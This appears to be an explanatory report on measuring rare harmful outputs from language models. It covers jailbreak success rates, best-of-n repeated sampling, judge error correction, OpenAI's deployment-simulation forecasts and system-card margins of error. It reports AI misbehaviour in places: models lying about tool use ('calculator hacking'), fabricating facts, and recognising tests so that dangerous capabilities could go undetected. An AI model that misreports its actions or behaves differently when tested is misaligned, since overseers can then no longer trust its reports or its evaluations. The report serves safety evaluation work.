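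The gap can be large even within one benchmark. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 0.9–3.4% of the plain queries and 12–30% of the adversarial ones. The plain queries were about risky subjects, so the rate for ordinary traffic would probably be lower. The adversarial rate also depends on the mix of methods. Asking a model to extract an answer hidden in an acrostic succeeded 91% of the time, while telling it not to refuse succeeded 6% of the time. The pooled adversarial rate over all four models is 20% if each prompt has equal weight and 24% if each method does.

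An evaluator would have to know how often users attack to turn an attack success rate into a harm rate. If 20% of attacks succeed and one query in 100,000 is an attack, attacks cause two harmful outputs per million queries. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, they cause 200 per million. The red-team sample provides only the success rate, and it excludes harmful replies to ordinary queries.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate usually counts goals achieved, not attacks that worked, so it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. They examine an earlier paper that compared its own method's 89% success rate with a rival's 31% on the same model. The paper sampled 392 responses per goal for its own method and counted the goal as achieved if the best one passed the judge, but the rival method had one response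 per goal. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

In one experiment, researchers sent each of 160 prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no attack and at a setting that makes outputs more random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a successful jailbreak. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different judges, but they suggest that much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness came from repetition.

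Some of the 160 prompts were not harmful, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence of danger. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

### The same request in other words

In their forecasts, Angell and colleagues used 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, written by the language model Grok-3 with no attempt to bypass safeguards. The importance-sampling estimates still often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the table gives the estimates for the original wording and the riskiest of its 25 paraphrases.

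| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The right-hand column overstates the typical effect because it shows the maximum of 25 values, and nobody could check the smallest estimates in the left-hand column by plain sampling. The high estimates are more reliable because plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful outputs, at rates in line with the estimates.

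If a user is equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the request's harm probability on Llama 3.1 8B is at least 0.28/26, or about 1%. That is about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording, so even a very precise measurement of the original can be wrong about the request. Differences in wording are part of τ² in the variance formula, but a test with one wording per request can estimate their contribution only if the wordings are a random sample of those people use. Benchmarks usually don't meet this condition, because their authors write a single version of each request themselves.

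### Search that learns from its results

Red-teamers rarely draw prompts independently, because they adjust each attempt after seeing the previous answer. Software testers had already encountered the statistical consequences of this in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail.

*STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species, such as parts of the program that no earlier input had reached. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next input finds a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs n. To see why this works, suppose a species appears in each independent sample with probability q. It appears exactly once in n samples with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves q(1 − q)^(n−1), the chance that the species is absent from n − 1 samples and appears in the next.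 Summing over all species gives the chance of a discovery. If 10,000 independent prompts turn up 12 kinds of harm once each, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind is at most about 0.12%.

The estimate can be too high if one input reveals many species. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) count the inputs that contain a once-seen species instead of counting the species. This cut the median error to a fifth of its original size in their tests. Fuzzers can use such estimates before they find any bug, because every input reaches some code. Language models have no accepted equivalent of code coverage, and a red-team sample without harmful outputs has no kinds of harm to count.

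A more serious problem is that test inputs are often not independent. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators built for independent inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusts them might need a fuzzing campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

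The rule of three can understate the risk when an attack program improves during a test. Suppose a program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success on each of its first 9,000 attempts, then learns from near misses and has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each of the next 1,000. About a third of such tests would end with no harmful output. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03%, although the program now succeeds 0.1% of the time and may still be improving.

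Adaptive testing can also make a model look worse than it is. If a red-teamer stops at the first harmful output, after n attempts, the natural estimate of the harmful-output rate is 1/n. For independent attempts at a true rate of 0.1%, this estimate is on average about seven times too high, because a few early successes give very large values. The bias disappears if the red-teamer instead stops at the r-th harmful output, with r at least 2, and reports (r − 1)/(n − 1).

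Testers can use an attack program that learns and still get valid statistics if they freeze the program after it has learned and then draw a fresh sample of its attacks. The interval calculated from that sample applies only to the frozen version, not to an attacker who keeps learning. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) places a similar limit on estimates of undiscovered software vulnerabilities, which apply only to attackers with no more resources than the tester and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

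### When false alarms outnumber harmful outputs

Suppose the prompts are a proper random sample, the true harm rate is one in 10,000, and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags about 1,000 of the others. If it also catches 90 of the harmful ones, it flags 1,090 in all. The usual 95% interval for the flagged share runs from 0.103% to 0.116%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but even its lower end is more than ten times the true harm rate of 0.01%.

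The standard correction dates from work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language-model judges. Write s for the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and f for its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. The expected share of flagged outputs is r = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

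p = (r − f)/(s − f).

The evaluator estimates s and f from outputs that people have also labelled. With n outputs for the judge, plus m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs with human labels, the corrected estimate has a variance of approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

As p falls, the last term in the numerator goes to zero, but the first two approach f(1 − f)/n and f(1 − f)/m₀. The standard error therefore stops shrinking, and the relative error grows as 1/p. With a perfect judge, it would grow only as 1/√p. The table uses s = 90%, f = 0.1%, a million judged outputs, and human labels for 10,000 harmless and 200 harmful outputs.

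| True harm rate | Share flagged | Relative error, perfect judge | Relative error, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 3% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 10% | 350% |

In the last row, the 10,000 harmless outputs contain about ten false alarms, so f has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, three times the harm rate. The corrected estimate is negative in roughly 40% of tests. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero in such cases. Even if the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the relative error would be 37%. People would have to label about 900,000 harmless outputs to make the uncertainty from f as small as that from the million outputs, so the judge would save very little work.

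A test against a fixed limit has the same weakness. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit L on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (s − f)L on the share of outputs the judge flags. For L = 0.01% and the judge in the table, the converted limit is 0.109%. The judge would flag 0.1% of outputs even from a model that never caused harm, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.009 percentage points.

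### How often safety judges are wrong

Recent audits report false positive rates far above 0.1%. Yang and colleagues compared seven safety judges with reference labels for about 35,000 answers to their adversarial prompts. Other language models produced most of the labels, and three experts checked samples. WildGuard had the lowest false positive rate, 3.1%, but flagged only 23% of the unsafe answers. YuFeng-XGuard caught the most unsafe answers, 64%, and flagged 12% of the safe ones.

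Three smaller audits compared a judge's verdicts with people's. *SARSteer* (2025) checked 500 answers from models that take speech as input, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked 855 from agents with long-term memory. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270 answers and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but both figures appear to be shares of all 270 answers. The reported precision implies how many answers were harmless and how many were harmful. Dividing the false positives by the harmless answers and the false negatives by the harmful ones gives about 13% for both.

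| Audit | Harmless outputs | Judge flagged | Harmful outputs | Judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, seven judges | about 28,000 | 3% to 69% | about 7,000 | 36% to 77% |
| *SARSteer* | 314 | 14% | 186 | 2% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 678 | 17% | 177 | 1% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 75 | 13% | about 195 | 13% |

Most of these outputs are responses to risky prompts and are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so false positive rates are probably much lower in everyday use. But the smaller audits could not have shown that a judge is accurate enough to measure rare harm. Even if a judge had raised no false alarms on 678 harmless outputs, the upper bound on its false positive rate would have been 0.4%.

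*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because its judge missed more harmful outputs than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. That reasoning works only when harm is common. A judge with false positive rate f and sensitivity s overstates the true harm rate p whenever p is below f/(f + 1 − s), which is one half if the false positive and false negative rates are both 13%. About 72% of the audited answers were harmful, so the judge understated the rate. On a model with a true rate of 5%, the same judge would flag about 17% of outputs.

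Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models, all of which the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. People labelled 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints this as 78%, but its counts and its description of the scores support the lower figure.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. Because the selection contains only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, it has an unusual share of hard cases and provides no information about harm that StrongREJECT missed. Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge, but on answers to plain queries without attacks, so the 22% doesn't apply directly to their results.

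### Error rates that change from model to model

Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that this is not generally valid, because the error rates can depend on what the judge reads. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's balance of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems.

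When harm is rare, even a small difference in how often the judge wrongly flags each model's outputs can distort a comparison. If two models both have a harm rate of 0.01%, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's harmless outputs and 0.2% of the other's, the second model will look nearly twice as dangerous. The judge could make more errors on the second model simply because that model writes longer refusals that repeat words from the question.

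*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proposes reporting J = s − f for each model. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², and a difference in J between models warns against applying the same judge error rates to all of them. In a test on biology questions, where the judge had to recognise correct answers, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Fiedler also found a case in which using shared error rates produced a confident comparison in the wrong direction. But a high J is not enough when harm is rare. The judge in the correction table has a J of 0.899, and its corrected estimate at a harm rate of 0.01% still has a relative error of 350%.

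### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs by hand

An evaluator can avoid estimating s and f by having people check every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of harmful outputs is the number confirmed among the flagged outputs, plus the harmful share of the unflagged sample multiplied by the total number of unflagged outputs. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a more general version, in which a classifier sorts content into bins and people label a random sample from each. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide what counts as harmful.

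In the earlier example, people would label the 1,090 flagged outputs and confirm 90 as harmful, which removes the false alarms. The other 998,910 outputs contain ten harmful ones that the judge missed. If people label 10,000 of these at random, there is a 90% chance that they find no harmful ones, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 300 missed harmful outputs in the million. After including sampling error in the 90 confirmed outputs, the harm rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 410 per million. If the random sample did contain one harmful output, it would add 100 per million to the estimate. Lowering the bound on missed harm to ten per million would take about 300,000 labels.

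Evaluators can use the labels better by checking suspicious outputs more often and weighting each checked output by one divided by its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) uses this design to estimate what share of views on a platform goes to content that breaks a policy. A language model labels the content, so its errors still need a separate analysis. The design works best when missed harm looks at least somewhat suspicious. Harm that the scoring model scores as entirely safe has a small chance of selection and a large weight, like the harmful stories that a poor substitute distribution almost never produces.

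Human labelers also make mistakes. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. If people wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs will contain about ten such mistakes. These would add 1,000 per million to the estimated harm rate when the true rate is 100 per million. A second review of every output marked harmful would catch most of these mistakes, but some cases have no clear answer. Yang and colleagues excluded 1.3% of the adversarial responses as disputed when calculating their rates, and that share is 130 times a harm rate of one in 10,000.

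### Models that recognise a test

All of these corrections assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never causes harm on those, but otherwise behaves as it does in use. The measured harm rate would then be a tenth of the true rate. More prompts and a perfect judge would narrow the interval around that figure but would not correct the underestimate.

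## Predicted and observed rates in deployed systems

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations, and after release they can check its estimates against actual traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did both at OpenAI and describe the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

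1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a judge, in this case GPT-5, flag the replies that fall into each category of misbehaviour. The flagged share is the forecast for the new model.
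5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat only.

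### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. The 60 pairs had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

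The correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts are. Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of 1.5 for both. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

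| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

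Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The scoring rule measures how probable each forecast made the observed count. If the forecast is p, the observed rate is q and both are small, the forecast costs about

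q·ln(q/p) − q + p

per reply, compared with a perfect forecast. For a given ratio of q to p, this cost is proportional to q, so common behaviours dominate the average. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it cost more than the one for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured simulation. Without lying about tools, where simulation did very well, it would have favoured the old rates by much more. The test therefore says little about the rarest categories in either direction.

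OpenAI puts more weight on the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between the two models. Simulation predicted the new model's rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group.

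The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not strictly made before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Comparison with adversarial prompts

Simulation did better than OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

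Williams and colleagues converted the adversarial results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the adversarial estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Failure rates on adversarial prompts are hard to convert into rates in ordinary use, as the results for hateful content show. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the challenging prompts, but the judge flagged only 0.038% of its ordinary replies, a rate about 400 times lower. With GPT-5.2, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell by a factor of nearly 8, while the rate of flagged ordinary replies fell by a factor of about 2. For extremism, every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so that test did not reflect the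 increase in the rate in real traffic from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

All of these comparisons use flagged replies, before any correction for the judge's errors. The forecast and the check both rely on the same judge, so they can agree even if the judge is wrong both times.

### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. A later automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies showed that searching simulated replies before release would have revealed it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

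Sampling error cannot explain this difference. The replay used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies. The exact 95% interval for three events in 200,000 is 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. At the real rate, the simulation would have contained about 70 flagged replies, and the chance of getting three or fewer would have been practically zero.

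To locate the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the prompts were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. The full error is a product of two ratios:

observed / forecast = (observed / replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations / forecast).

The first ratio measures the error from the environment, and the second measures the change in prompts between the two releases. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for at least a factor of 8 (21/2.5) of the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT used. They have since fixed this.

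Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read and change files as they work. The team had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tested the realism on internal OpenAI coding sessions. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model had a copy of the code, the record of the original session, past tool responses and read-only network access. Realistic continuations may still contain misbehaviour at the wrong rate, so this test provides weaker evidence than a forecast checked against traffic.

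Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's traffic. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This increase is modest given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

### The lowest rates the method can detect

A third registered hypothesis held that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of 0.003% or more. The search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

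The threshold follows from three assumptions: the search notices any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times, there are at most 10 new kinds, and the total chance of missing one above the threshold should be at most 5%. Each kind then gets an error allowance of 0.5%. The chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases falls to 0.5% when the expected number is 20, so the threshold is

20/700,000 ≈ 0.00286%.

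For a service with a million messages a day, this is about 29 cases a day. Ten new kinds of case, each just below the threshold, could together cause nearly 290 a day. For a sample of the same size, the rule of three would give a bound of about 4 a day, but only if the search never missed a case. The evidence that 10 cases are enough for this search is limited to one behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

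The threshold also applies to traffic after release. Under the same assumptions, a simulation with 200,000 conversations would have a threshold of 0.01%, or 100 cases a day.

For known categories, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit is generous, because at that rate 200,000 conversations contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A relative error of 32%, as in the running example, requires ten expected cases and therefore a rate of at least 1 in 20,000. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which the method would probably miss. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would introduce the difficulties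 of importance sampling.

### How often models recognised a test

Replaying real conversations removed most of the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or from a test, and they had two monitors read the model's written reasoning. One monitor checked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other checked for any reasoning about how the model's behaviour was being overseen.

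| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
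| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows what a model can recognise when asked, often from obvious cues such as the format of an exam question. It doesn't show that the model noticed anything while working. Most of the 26.8% in the next column comes from one of the 15 scheming tests, which was about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied over half of the samples and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the other tests had a rate of zero.

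The figures for real and simulated traffic are nearly equal, which is good evidence that models' ability to recognize tests did little to distort these forecasts. The evidence is weaker for models that recognize a test without saying so in their written reasoning, because two of the three measures rely on that reasoning.

### Incident lists

Companies also publish lists of incidents, as OpenAI did in 2026 for misbehaviour by its agents. Such a list can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. It does not give a rate, because it omits the exposure, which is the number of tasks in which the failure could have occurred. Twenty incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand over 20,000 tasks, but one in a billion over 20 billion. The count also excludes incidents that went unnoticed or unreported.

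Exposure matters for trends too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares recorded incidents involving self-driving vehicles with the miles such vehicles drove in California. The monthly count rose slightly over time while the rate per million miles fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, because some of the incidents happened outside California.

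US regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police: 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies. These counts don't show whether Zoox was safer than Waymo, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

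Counts can still show which kinds of failure make up the total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage, so its results don't measure crash rates. A list of AI incidents could support the same kind of comparison if reporting were equally complete for every type of failure.

### Driverless cars, where both numbers exist

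Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the counts. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8%, so the expected number is 55/0.948, or about 58, and Waymo had 3. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals calculated from these counts, and they treat the human rate as known. Waymo found that uncertainty about the human rate barely matters, because people drive so many more miles.

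| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval | Waymo's rate: upper limit / lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% | 1.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% | 14 |

The interval for the reduction widens from about 5 percentage points for any injury to 14 for serious injury. The last column shows the loss of precision more clearly. The top of the interval for Waymo's injury-crash rate is 1.3 times the bottom, while for serious crashes it is 14 times the bottom. Even the top of the serious-crash interval is far below the human rate.

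For injury crashes, the more common outcome, sampling error is no longer the main uncertainty. Waymo's benchmark assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, well outside the sampling interval. The IIHS study used its own rules for which crashes to count and found a similar reduction of 81% per mile, although it relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

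Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3/271.3, or 0.011 fatal crashes per million miles. That is about a nineteenth of the human rate for crashes causing serious injury or death. If fewer than one in 19 of those human crashes are fatal, even having no fatal crashes over this distance could not yet show an improvement over human drivers.

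Waymo's miles also come from many software versions, and the comparison covers only surface streets. The record is therefore strong evidence about past driving in those conditions, but less direct evidence about a new version or freeways.

### Common, rare and never-observed harms

Field data quickly give a precise estimate of how often a common behaviour is flagged. At 35 cases per 100,000, a day with a million messages produces about 350 flags, which gives a relative sampling error of 5%. After that, the judge's mistakes and drift in the rate matter more than sampling error. In the OpenAI data, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

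A model can be replaced before a rare harm has occurred often enough for its rate to be estimated precisely. The sample from GPT-5.1 covers four weeks, and the one from GPT-5.2 begins two days later. At a million messages a day, four weeks is 28 million messages, in which a harm with a rate of one in ten million would occur about three times. With three cases, as with Waymo's three serious crashes, the upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end. Someone would also have to find those cases among the judge's false alarms.

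If a complete and accurate check of all 28 million messages found no case, the upper bound on the rate would be about one in nine million. That bound would apply to the released model and the way people used it in those weeks. Williams and colleagues caution that new abilities may bring harms that old conversations don't elicit, so a clean deployment record can't rule out those harms in the next model, and neither can replaying the old conversations with it.

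## What evaluation reports say about tail uncertainty, and what they should say

Before a model has a track record, the public learns about its failures mainly from its system card, the report its developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives margins of error for many of its safety results. Anthropic had already reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% ± 0.29% for Claude Opus 4.1. But these margins are for averages, and they are least reliable when failures are rarest.

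### Margins near 100%

One of the tests consists of 300 election-related requests that break Anthropic's rules. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% ± 0.66% of them, or 299 out of 300. The margin matches a 95% interval from the normal approximation, which here runs from 99.01% to an impossible 100.33%. Mythos 5, the previous model, scored 100%, with no margin reported. The normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, which makes a perfect score look certain.

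Exact methods work in both cases. The table applies them to four results from the card, with a two-sided interval where there was one failure and a one-sided upper bound where there were none. The last two rows come from Gray Swan, an outside company that ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1.

| Test | Published result | Failure rates the test cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Election requests, Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% ± 0.66% harmless | 0.01% to 1.8% |
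| Election requests, Mythos 5 | 100% harmless | up to 1.0% |
| Harmful questions, automated attacker | 0 successes in 100 | up to 3.0% |
| Exploits for known vulnerabilities, automated attacker | 0 successes in 24 | up to 12% |

The two election results are practically the same, although only one has a margin. All four calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample from some population. Anthropic describes the election prompts as "grounded in patterns observed in real usage", which is a weaker claim than random sampling.

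Small tests also make it easy for a model's results to fall "within the margin of error" of another's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses this phrase for election results slightly below those of Opus 5. If one model gave five harmful answers to 300 prompts and another gave none, a standard significance test at the 5% level would still find no significant difference. The phrase means that the evaluation could not distinguish the models, but readers may think it means the models are equally safe.

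### What is missing from the headline figures

The main harmlessness test in the Fable 5.1 card covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% ± 0.73% and Opus 5 scored 96.34% ± 0.16%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts alongside these rates. If the answers were independent, the margins would imply about 3,600 answers for Fable 5.1 and about 50,000 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's wider margin could come from a smaller test or from a method that accounts for related prompts, and a reader can't tell which.

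The results also don't include an error rate for the grader. Anthropic calls its grading of this test "deliberately conservative" and explains that many flagged answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The 5.33% failure rate is therefore the share of answers that were flagged, and the share that would have hurt anyone is probably lower. The missing error rate matters more with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, where only 0.47% of answers failed and a small false positive rate could account for most of those failures.

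Where Anthropic does give full counts, the outputs are often related. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times, and it refused 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. That difference would be about 3.5 standard errors if all 610 runs were independent, but about 1.1 if each request always got the same response. The actual figure is somewhere in between. Comparing the two models request by request would narrow the range, but the table has only the percentages. Its caption warns that the best scores are highlighted without accounting for the margin of error.

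A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model handled all 160 conversations well, an evaluator who treated them as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.9%. Counting each scenario as a single observation instead gives 17%.

The card describes the effort behind its outside red-teaming well. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts with a similar result. The rule of three doesn't apply to either figure, because skilled attackers adapt to each answer. A report should present these results as evidence of how much effort an attack takes, not as a failure rate.

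OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployment come closer to a usable tail report. Williams and colleagues state which traffic they sampled, how many conversations they used and how common a new failure must be for their search to find it. To avoid dividing by zero when they compare rates, they replace the observed rate of K flagged replies in N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). This smoothed rate works for that purpose, but a reader who took it for an upper bound would be too optimistic. For zero flagged replies in 200,000, the smoothed rate is about one in 400,000, while the 95% upper bound is six times higher, at about one in 67,000.

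### How common is the problem?

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten safety papers. Nine discussed residual risk or uncertainty, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. A separate audit of eight papers looked for structured accounts of uncertainty, such as a quantified statement of the remaining risk, and the scores were close to zero. So authors usually acknowledge uncertainty but rarely quantify it. The pilot was small and coded by one person, but Navaie properly gives a 95% interval for the zero result on independent checks, which reaches 27.8%. System cards should likewise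 give an interval when they report a score of 100%.

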